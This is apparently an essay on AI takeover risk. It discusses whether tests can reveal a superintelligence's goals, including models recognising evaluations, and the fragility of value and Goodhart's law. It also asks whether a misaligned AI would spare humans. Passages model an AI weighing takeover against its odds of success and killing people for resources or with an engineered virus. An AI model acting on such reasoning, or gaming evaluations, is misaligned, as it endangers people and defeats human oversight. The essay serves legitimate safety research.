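Tests on present models can't show what a superintelligence would want. No test has given a model a real and nearly certain chance to take control of the world, so nobody has seen what any model would do with one. Present models also haven't had the chance to invent ways of satisfying their goals that defeat the purpose of their training, as humans did with sucralose, which satisfies an evolved taste for sugar but provides almost no energy. Today's results wouldn't reveal a bad goal that makes no difference to today's tasks, or a good one that breaks down only under far greater optimisation.

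Good results are also hard to interpret if models can tell they are being tested. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they examined, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

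In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's current models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. It is not evidence for either alien or human-like goals, and its main reason for thinking the risk low would not apply to a superintelligence, which by definition has the abilities that current models lack.

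Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, "by virtue of being more intelligent and having more options". Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to do harm, then train and test it again before giving it more freedom. The gap between training and use might then be small at each step. This is a reasonable plan for preventing a takeover, but if it failed, the AI that took over would have faults that had remained through all the testing.

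For the same reason, the typical behaviour of AI systems is a poor guide to what would follow a takeover. Suppose that of every hundred superintelligences people might build, 90 would follow instructions and never seize power, eight would have human-like faults, and two would have alien, open-ended goals. Say that 5% of those with human-like faults would take over, because most of them only want to finish their tasks, and that half of the alien ones would. The share of takeovers by AIs with alien goals is then

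(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71.

With these invented numbers, only 2% of AI systems would have alien goals, but those systems would be responsible for 71% of takeovers. The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of AIs with human-like faults would seize power. If enough of them were ambitious and malicious that they seized power as often as the AIs with alien goals, the alien share of takeovers would fall to 20%.

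## How much value a small error in goals would cost

Some faults that survive an AI's training might be small, such as caring about people but giving too little weight to their freedom. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, even a small error could be ruinous once a superintelligence had reshaped the galaxies to suit its goals. Whether he is right depends on the kind of error, how hard the AI pursues its goals, and how different good things combine to make a future good.

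### Three minds with one thing missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one.

One of them never gets bored, so it finds the best experience it can have and repeats it until the end of time. The experience may be wonderful, but nobody ever learns anything new and no friendship ever deepens, so Yudkowsky thinks nearly all value has been lost. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, would disagree, because changing the most pleasant possible experience could only make it worse.

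Yudkowsky regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as a quirk of our evolution that most other minds would lack. Some people expect any successful mind to get bored, since boredom makes creatures explore, but he answers that an efficient explorer eventually stops. Someone who moves to a new town tries many restaurants at first, because a good find will improve hundreds of later meals. If she cared only about the quality of the food, she would end up ordering the same dish every night.

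Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The hedonist again sees no loss. People who think welfare means getting what one wants couldn't say that this mind was badly off, because it wants only the feelings and gets them. They could still object that this is not what humans wanted for the future.

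The last mind values everything humans value except experience, so it makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Here the hedonist agrees with Yudkowsky that the future is worthless. Those who disagree think knowledge or beauty is good even if nobody is aware of it. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

A reader can reject one or two of these verdicts and still think value is fragile. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, and he accepts that losing some others would not. But each of the minds he describes lacks a whole value, and Grace objects that this is a very particular way for values to differ slightly. Two people who disagree about how much novelty a good life needs also have slightly different values, but neither would repeat one experience forever.

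Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) concludes from this that no simple goal would make a superintelligence safe, and that it would need to learn human values in detail and build on them. In a longer version of the paper, he criticises a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in which an AI would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then try to produce more of it. Yudkowsky worries that such an AI might fill space with tiny smiling faces that belong to nobody.

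### What happens to a good that the goal leaves out

An AI can destroy something without disliking it. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on AI safety research, retells a story about a Soviet factory whose managers were rewarded for the number of nails they made, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made a few nails that were more like lumps of steel. The managers had nothing against useful nails, but making them would have used metal and effort that could go toward the target.

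This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The most relevant to a superintelligence is *extremal Goodhart*, in which a measure tracks the real goal in ordinary situations but takes its highest values in extraordinary ones, where it no longer tracks that goal. For example, people today who smile more are probably happier on average, but the arrangement of matter that contains the most smiles contains no people.

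*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person gives a powerful AI a goal that mentions only some of the features of the world that the person cares about. More of each feature is always better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The AI keeps improving the world by the standard of its goal for as long as it can.

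Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature left out of the AI's goal will be at its lowest level. If such a feature were any higher, the AI could better achieve its goal by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature the goal includes, so the world would not yet have settled.

Their main theorem is about how bad this can get. Let U(s) be the value of a state of the world s to the person, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that there are enough resources to produce it. The theorem assumes that for every level of value u, the set

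{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually arrive at something impossible or terrible. On this assumption, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually makes the person as badly off as one likes to imagine, provided that some unmentioned feature can fall low enough.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. When the AI's goal included only two of the features, no matter which two, total value rose at first and then fell below where it had started. But the loss need not be enormous. If no feature can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20,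 with each feature at 5, and an AI that cares about only two of them would still reach about 14.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth identifies this gap between a loss and a disaster as one of the theorem's problems. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The highest possible total, x + y, is about 6.6. An AI that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to zero and reaches a total of 4.25. That is a loss for people who started with three of each, but a small gain for those who started with two. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero.

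Neth also points out that the theorem's assumption fails if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Many people think there is such a limit, and an incomplete goal could still do harm even then. Neth therefore suggests weaker assumptions. If every best possible world contains more than the minimum of some feature the AI ignores, the world the AI produces will not be among the best. If completely losing one such feature would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved, the AI will eventually make the world worse.

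These assumptions are easier to accept than the original one, but they establish less, since a future can fall short of the best by 1% or by 99%. Comparing the future with the present doesn't help much either, because a future that used billions of galaxies could be far better than today's Earth and still waste nearly all of its potential.

The amount of most goods that a takeover might eliminate, such as friendship, discovery and play, can't fall below zero. (Suffering is different, since an AI could create vast amounts of it.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore give a good reason to expect a thorough maximiser to eliminate whatever its goal leaves out, but no general reason to think that what remained would be worthless. They also prove that people can avoid the problem in their model by regularly updating the AI's goal, but nobody could do that after a takeover.

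### Adding values and multiplying them

The value lost to a small error in goals depends on how goods combine. For example, we could divide 100 units of resources between two goods, with a units going to one and b to the other. If the total value is √a + √b, each good is valuable without the other, but each additional unit of it adds less than the last. If the total value is √(ab), neither good has any value without the other. In both cases, the best division is 50 units each.

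The table gives the share of the best possible value that would remain if an AI divided the resources to suit its own goal.

| What the AI maximises | Units for a and b | Value is √a + √b | Value is √(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 and 0 | 71% | 0% |
| 0.9a + 0.1b | 100 and 0 | 71% | 0% |
| 0.9√a + 0.1√b | 98.8 and 1.2 | 78% | 22% |
| a^0.9 × b^0.1 | 90 and 10 | 89% | 60% |

An AI that ignores b keeps most of the value if a and b add, and none if they multiply. Giving b a little weight can preserve some of the value, but only if the AI values each extra unit of a less as it gets more. An AI that maximises 0.9a + 0.1b produces the same outcome as one that gives b no weight. It spends nothing on b, because each unit of resources adds nine times as much to its goal when spent on a.

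The difference grows with the number of goods. If an AI omits one of ten goods and treats the others equally, it loses only about 5% of the value when the goods' square roots are added, but all of it when the goods are multiplied. Multiplication can also greatly reduce the value when the AI omits nothing. If a future's value is the product of ten factors and the AI achieves 90% of each, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 44 such factors, it would be about 1%. Averaging the factors would give 90% however many there were.

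Yudkowsky's three examples of minds are persuasive to the extent that the missing value multiplies all the others, so that they are worth nothing without it. This is most plausible for experience, since it is hard to see what friendship or adventure would be worth if nobody experienced them. It is much less plausible for music. A civilisation without music would be missing something, but few people would call it worthless. Human values probably include a few essentials that multiply and a long list of other goods that mostly add. If so, an AI that omitted an essential would ruin the future, one that underweighted an essential could do anything from slight to severe damage, and one that omitted one of the other goods would do little harm.

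### How large the error has to be

Whether an error in goals counts as small depends on how one measures it. One measure is the largest gap, across all possible futures, between a future's true value and the value the AI assigns to it. A small error by this measure can cause only a small loss. If the gap is at most ε, the future the AI chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the AI can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best future by at most ε. An AI that was never wrong by more than 1% of the best possible value would therefore lose at most 2% of it.

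Nobody could check every possible future, however, and an AI that values nearly all of them correctly may still choose one that it values wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two trains approaching a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because they would crash. The AI agrees about the other three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains.

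Cross and colleagues then prove that, if the world can vary continuously, no limit on how often an AI may disagree with humans would exclude such an AI, unless the limit is zero. However rare the disagreements must be, some goal would pass the test and still rank the worst possible future highest. They construct such a goal by taking human values and adding a very narrow spike in value at the worst outcome. The spike covers so few possible futures that a test would almost certainly miss it, but a powerful enough optimiser would find it.

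They also consider an AI that values everything humans value but makes different trade-offs. This is a better model of a near miss than Yudkowsky's three minds. For example, an AI running a restaurant might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but serve so many cheap meals that nobody was satisfied. Such an AI would never waste resources, so it would end up in a world where nobody could increase one good without reducing another. The most value we could lose is the difference between the best and the worst of these worlds. In the example with 100 units, any AI that valued both goods would keep at least 71% of the value if value is the sum of the goods' square roots, but could keep almost none if value is the product of the two goods.

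Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs show that disastrous goals exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They describe the goal with the spike as not particularly natural. An AI that shared all our values except for an intense desire for the worst possible outcome would have goals mathematically close to ours, but it is hard to imagine how training would create it. Estimating the danger would require knowing which goals training favours. Assuming that it favours simple ones isn't enough, because which goals count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

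### How much optimisation it takes

An AI with a flawed goal may do well while its options are limited and badly once it has more of them. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models this by treating the AI's score for each option as the option's true value plus an independent error. Choosing the highest-scoring option remains a good policy however many options there are if very large errors are extremely rare, as very tall people are, but if such errors are common enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors.

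For example, suppose the true values of possible plans range from 0 to 100. An AI judges nearly all plans to within five points, but it overrates one plan in a million by between a thousand and a million points. If it chooses among a hundred plans, it will almost certainly find a very good one. If it chooses among a billion, about a thousand will be wildly overrated, and it will pick the one with the largest error. That plan will be about as good as one chosen at random.

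El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise find that Goodhart's law depends on how common large errors are. They distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation becomes useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form can arise when the AI's errors are related to the true value, for instance if the plans it overrates most are also unusually bad. The simpler model's weakest assumption is that errors are independent, since a misaligned AI would probably make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

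Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate the idea that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. This could be true even if no AI ever posed a danger, because the amount of optimisation required might be impossible in practice. A useful forecast would have to specify how much optimisation makes an error of a given size dangerous, and nobody has worked this out for a superintelligence.

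Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is dangerous. Training always leaves some gap between what developers intend and what the AI does, and we can't tell a harmless gap from a disastrous one until it is too late. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the danger begins at a low level of optimisation.

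Carlsmith thinks that how hard an AI optimises matters most when its values are close to ours. If an AI wants paperclips, even weak optimisation for them will produce little that humans value. But an AI that valued "schmonesty", a slightly different concept from honesty, might cause trouble only once it searched through very unusual options. He also doubts that every advanced agent would maximise anything. An AI might follow rules it won't break to get better results, or care only about the next few decades.

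*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several studies of how limiting an AI's optimisation could reduce the harm from badly specified goals. One proposal is the *quantiliser*, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its options instead of taking the very best. In the example of the billion plans, it would choose among ten million, of which only about a thousand are wildly overrated, so it would almost always pick a good one. A quantiliser would be a safer ruler than a maximiser with the same goal. But an AI that had seized the world would be less likely than most to have been built this way, and it could spend billions of years looking for better options.

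Several AIs might not be safer than one. Carlsmith imagines a group of AIs dividing the universe, with one making paperclips, another staples and another thumb-tacks. This diversity would help us only if at least one of the AIs wanted something we value. He suspects that rivalry between AIs might produce something healthier, as it sometimes does between people, but he hasn't found a convincing account of how.

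### Whether AIs could learn values as they learn faces

Grace's best-known objection to value fragility is an analogy with human faces. AI systems that learned from photographs can generate faces that look entirely real, even though nobody could write down exactly what makes a picture look like a face. A written description with a few mistakes might produce something horrible. Human values may be complicated too, but AI systems can learn complicated things from examples without anyone describing them. If a system's mistakes about values were as minor as its mistakes about faces, a future built on what it had learned might be very good.

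This is a strong reply to the idea that developers would have to specify human values by hand, which seemed a more serious obstacle in 2009 and 2011 than it does now. But as with honesty, an AI could understand boredom or friendship well without caring about either.

The usual answer to Grace is that an AI might judge ordinary lives as well as any human does and still badly misjudge the future it scores highest. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the most cat-like image. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and meaningless patterns unless they add constraints that keep the image natural.

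The strength of this answer depends on how the AI uses its idea of a good future. If it tried to create a typical example of the futures thoughtful people would approve of, it would be like the program that generates faces, and its small errors might stay small. If it searched for the future with the highest score, it would be much more likely to choose one that scored well because of an error. The AI might also keep learning and correct some of its errors, as Grace's defenders suggest, but only if it wanted to get human values right.

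Grace also argues that errors matter less if people can correct AIs faster than the AIs gain influence. That is a reason to hope that a takeover never happens, but it gives no reason to think the errors would matter less after one.

### Fragility as a reason to take over

Carlsmith points out that value fragility plays two roles in arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky first used it as a claim about how good the future would be after an AI took over. If small differences in values lead to very different ideal futures, an AI would also see little value in a future run by humans, which might give it a reason to take over.

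Value fragility matters to an AI's decision to take over only when a takeover would be difficult. An AI that could take over easily, by methods it had no objection to, might do so even if a human future would give it 99% of what it wanted, because it could still gain the last 1%. Even a superintelligence with excellent values might be tempted. Value fragility may still explain why we would regret such a takeover.

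An AI whose takeover might fail risks losing the value it places on a future run by humans. Call that value B, on a scale where the AI's ideal future is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. Leaving aside any reluctance to harm people or break rules, the AI would gain by trying only if its chance of success was greater than B. An AI that valued the human future at 0.99 would need to be more than 99% sure of success, while one that valued it at 0.01 would need only more than a 1% chance. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power with AIs could make them less hostile, which would mean a higher B in this example.

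The harder a takeover is, the more likely it is that any AI attempting one has values far from ours, because an AI with nearly human values would usually have too much to lose. If takeover were easy, AIs with nearly human values might attempt it too, and some of them might create very good futures. The average takeover could therefore destroy less value if takeovers were easy, although there would probably be more of them.

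## Whether humans would be spared, and how much that would save

An AI with badly wrong goals might still leave humans alone, in which case the future would contain at least something we value. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely it is and on how much of the future's value one surviving planet could hold.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill us

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) thinks an AI that is indifferent to humans would kill everyone, for more than one reason.

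Living things contain energy that an AI could use to think faster or launch its ships sooner, and so reach some galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun holds far more energy than we do, as people often point out, but the AI would take both as long as collecting the biosphere's energy used less energy than it supplied.

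The AI could kill us without touching the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. It could also have a reason to kill us deliberately, since people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. Soares expects that killing us would be easier than watching us for ever.

Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress hope that the solar system is simply too big for an AI to bother with our part of it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts that the Earth's part is tiny. The share of the Sun's light that reaches us is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. With r for the Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, both in metres, that is

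πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about half a billionth. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Arnault could give any stranger $77 without noticing, but he doesn't do it just because he could. He would have to want to. A low price makes generosity easier for someone already inclined to it, and does nothing to create the inclination.

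An AI might also want so little that it never tried to capture most of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that would take the least effort.

### Whether we would be useful alive

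An indifferent AI would have a reason to keep us if we were useful to it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, thought an AI that valued simple explanations would love humans, because humans are good at finding them. The AI company xAI has planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, hoping it would then find humans interesting.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, tests this reasoning on an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and humans make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical or build factories that made wheels faster. Even if its idea of symmetry favoured the human body, living people wouldn't be the best examples of it. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person and store the clones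 using as few resources as possible, much as farmers who wanted more eggs and meat bred new chickens and packed them into sheds. Keeping people happy and free is almost never the most efficient way to achieve any other goal.

Economists have a well-known reply to the fear of being useless, the law of *comparative advantage*, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania is slower at both and needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both save time, with Freedonia working 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

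The law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking what the other party has. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than anything its owners would have sold. After the car arrived, hiring a horse still made sense at some price, but that price didn't always cover the cost of feeding the horse.

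Suppose a person needs ten units of energy a day to live, and does work that a machine could do for one unit. An AI gains nothing by spending more than one unit on the work, and it gains ten by cutting off the person's supply. Property rights normally stop an employer from doing this, but after a takeover nobody could enforce them. Soares adds that an AI able to rearrange our atoms could turn us into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needed no payment.

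Humans might escape mistreatment by an AI because they would be useless to it. Factory farms treat animals badly to get something from them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what survival under AI rule might be like, argues that an AI with mature technology would want nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to make them suffer for the sake of output. If it kept humans at all, it would probably do so because it cared about them to some degree. Humans are therefore much less likely to be farmed than to go extinct or to live fairly comfortably under AI rule.

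### What it would cost to spare us

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing us could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, mostly by letting it expand sooner. The fastest way for an AI to build up its industry would ruin the climate, which Christiano thinks is a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month.

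Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light years for the reachable universe makes it possible to check this. Each year of waiting takes one light year off it. Since volume goes with the cube of distance, a year's delay loses

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything within reach. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion, which is inside Christiano's range. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on deaths after a takeover for Redwood Research, also expects a delay of under a month and a cost well below a billionth.

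The AI would give up even less by leaving us enough sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep all of us going. That is roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the light that falls on the Earth, though growing food would take more. The Sun's matter might be harder to give up. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that an AI would need this mass for computers. Losing one star out of 10²² would be negligible in the long run, but leaving the Sun intact might delay the launch of the AI's first ships. The AI could avoid even this delay by using up the Sun and keeping people alive under lamps.

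Guarding us would also take few resources. Another commenter under Soares's essay observed that several superintelligent police officers per human would use far less energy than the human's own body. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from us below one in a billion by devoting less than a trillionth of its resources to security.

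Soares accepts that his essay covers only an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. An AI would gain so little from killing us that almost any preference about humans would outweigh that gain. It would spare us if it slightly wanted us alive, but not if it slightly wanted the Earth for something else.

### Whether slight care would be enough

Christiano thinks it would be odd for an AI not to care even slightly about humans. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods that most of us doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. He argues that preferences form messily, and that an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it in many ways. Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts once it has reflected on its values and gained great power, is almost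 as hard as making it care about everything we want.

An AI that cares slightly about humans might still devote no resources to sparing us. One reader of Redwood Research's notes compared this to stocking a pantry. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents fills the pantry with peaches rather than giving one per cent of it to apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but never face that choice, because sparing us always means giving up something it wants more.

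Another reader described an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would cost it eight billion points, as much as it would gain from eight million stars. The reader concluded that this AI would slow its expansion to keep us alive. But on Ord's figures, with 10²² stars in reach, a month's delay would cost it about 150 billion stars. It would be willing to wait for us for only a little over two minutes. (It might still save people in a way that took less time, such as moving them into shelters.)

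Greenblatt answers that he means a different sort of care, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for us even after learning how vast those resources were. Many humans care in this way. Few people, even among those who try to do the most good they can, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics say that humans behave this way because we respond too weakly to large numbers, and that a superintelligence would not share this weakness.

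However, human reluctance to kill is partly a matter of principle, not just a failure to calculate what could be gained. Most of us think there are things we may not do to people who already exist, whatever we could build in their place. An AI that had learned this from us might accept almost any sacrifice it was likely to face in order to spare us. An AI that cared only about how matter ended up would treat the matter we use like any other. Which is more likely depends on training, and the evidence that current models have human-like faults gives some support to Greenblatt's view.

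Even an AI that gave a fixed share of its resources to minor concerns could run short, because giving a billionth to each of a billion concerns would use up everything. Yudkowsky similarly argues that Arnault would run out of money before he could give away $77 three billion times. To be spared, humans would have to rank high among the AI's minor concerns. We would at least be more noticeable than most of the others, since nearly everything the AI learned from would be by us or about us.

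### Care in a form we would hate

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, but he expects it would build that thing instead of keeping us. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then decide to remove the suffering of wild animals. They might be pleased with the result, but it would no longer be the nature they started with.

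A weak interest in the Earth could also lead an AI to do many things other than leave us alone. One reader of the Redwood Research notes gave the examples of an AI that wanted to save the ecosystem, make the planet beautiful, maximise obedience to the law, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Developers or users might reward something close to each of these goals in training, and an AI could pursue any of them by getting rid of the present population.

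Some ways of sparing humans take fewer resources than others, which gives the AI a reason to choose a form of survival that many people would reject. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that scanning everyone's brain and running the minds on computers might take only a trillionth. He counts a forced scan as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. A discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI intent on using even less could keep only human genetic data and the contents of the internet, and restart humanity when it was convenient. Everyone now alive would die, but humanity would not be permanently extinct.

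Greenblatt asks what humans would do if they met aliens who didn't want to be replaced with computers. He expects that we would respect their wishes, and thinks an AI could easily pick up the same attitude of finding out what a weaker party wants and not doing the opposite. A critic replied by imagining a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality says that everyone, including children, should die and become paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. The example is a good reason to think our respect for other beings' wishes has limits, but a weaker reason to think an AI would overrule ours, since wanting to stay alive is not strange. It would be more worrying if an AI found our attachment to our bodies as foolish as we find the wish to become paperclips.

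### Whether anyone else would pay for us

An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare us if someone else made it worthwhile. For example, it could meet aliens who wanted humans to survive, and sell them either us or stored records of our brains. Soares finds the sale of records plausible, but doubts that this is what people have in mind when they hope to be left alone.

A stranger proposal relies on the idea, which some physicists accept, that the universe keeps splitting into branches in which events turn out differently. In some branches, humans build a superintelligence that does what they want. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that these humans run many simulations of AIs that seem to have just taken over. They would reward each AI that left its simulated humans a planet, perhaps by giving it ten planets in the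 real world. An AI that really had taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of the simulations, so giving up one planet for a good chance of ten would look worthwhile.

How much surviving humans must offer the AI depends on how often humans succeed. If they succeed in a tenth of the branches, they must offer about ten planets for each one the AI spares. Soares argues that the odds could be far worse, because by the time an AI takes over, very few of the ways events could still go would save the same people. If only one branch in 2⁷⁵ went well, the survivors would have to offer about 4 × 10²² stars for a single star, which is more than they could reach. Surviving humans from branches that split off much earlier would be more numerous, but many more doomed worlds would need their help.

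Other commenters doubted that the deal would hold. Wei Dai pointed out that nobody today can bind the people who would have to hand over the planets. Those people would already be safe and might prefer to keep them. Lucius Bushnaq noted that an AI that had won could run simulations of its own, so that its younger self would expect to get away with killing us. Matolcsi answered that the first AI to take over might not reason so well, and that humans would give up more to save the Earth than an AI would give up to be rid of it.

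Buyers might also want something other than our survival. A trader who was merely curious about humans could prefer frozen specimens to a living society, and a kind one might decide that the same payment would do more good creating a trillion happy beings elsewhere. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something we considered as bad as death, and estimates a roughly 75% chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep us alive, provided that they care about this kind of trade and nobody pays more for another outcome. That estimate seems too high, because the argument has many steps and nobody can test any of them.

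### How many people would die

Greenblatt's estimates, that about half of all people would die and that literal extinction is about 25% likely, combine three causes.

| Cause of death after a takeover | How deadly Greenblatt expects it to be | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that it kills a large share of people | 15% |
| The takeover itself | Kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |
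| A wish to kill or alter humans | 8% chance that it kills many people | 4% |

For industrial growth, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from care or from trade. He allows about a 15% chance that the motive makes no difference. The AI might be too impatient to wait a month, might be racing other AIs, or might never get round to protecting humans, as human organisations seldom get round to easy things that matter only slightly to them. That leaves 0.85 × 0.85, or about a 72% chance of protection. He raises this a little because some AIs might not want rapid growth.

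Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is war between AIs, because a few days' head start would hardly change the total resources they could collect but might decide which AI gets them. Next come deaths during the takeover, and then AIs whose preferences conflict with keeping humans alive, such as one that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre. He considers all three more likely than an AI killing us for resources out of pure indifference. Soares doesn't expect long wars between AIs because he thinks a single AI would quickly become too strong to fight.

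The takeover itself would probably be deadlier if the AI were only slightly more capable than humanity. Such an AI would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and one reader of Greenblatt's notes thought it would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without us. Greenblatt replied that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing might provoke a stronger response when the AI could have gained power quietly instead. But coups are a weak comparison, because people who seize a country usually want subjects, workers or at least foreign customers for its minerals, and an AI might need none of them.

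Others think humans are less likely to be spared. One reader of the Redwood Research notes found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%. The reader assigned 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches and 5–10% to trade with aliens. If 15% replaces Greenblatt's 85% and the rest of his calculation stays the same, the chance that humans are protected from industrial growth falls from about 72% to 13%. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the estimated chance of slight care, which has less evidence behind it than any other number in the calculation.

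Greenblatt has since become slightly more pessimistic. In a later exchange, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, from 25% to 35%. He also put the chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough about humans to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them at 35%. The person he was arguing with thought such care was at most 25% likely, and probably much less.

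### What survival would save

Life as a spared species might be very good. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans have excellent technology, no wars with their rulers and plenty of freedom within their allotment. But even with perfect technology, their share of matter would limit what they could do. People who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the ruling AIs could not, because they would not have enough matter to build such minds. After the stars had burned out, a civilisation with one solar system's worth of matter would have to shrink or stop long before one that had saved galaxies' worth.

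If value is linear in resources, the share of the future's value preserved by sparing humans equals the share of resources they keep. If value is bounded, it depends on how soon extra resources stop mattering, which is set by k in the rule v = x / (x + k), where v is value and x is resources. The table again assumes 10²² reachable stars.

| What humans keep | Linear standard | Bounded, k = a tenth of a star | Bounded, k = a trillion stars |
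|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 10⁻²² | 91% | 10⁻¹² |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Nearly 100% | 33% |
| A thousandth of everything | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The dispute about deaths therefore matters a great deal on a bounded standard and hardly at all on a linear one. If humans who avoid extinction keep one flourishing solar system, the bounded standard with the lower k values that outcome at 91% of the best possible. With Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction, the expected value is about 68% of the best possible (0.75 × 0.91). With a 15% chance, it is about 14%. On a linear standard, both results are zero to more than twenty decimal places.

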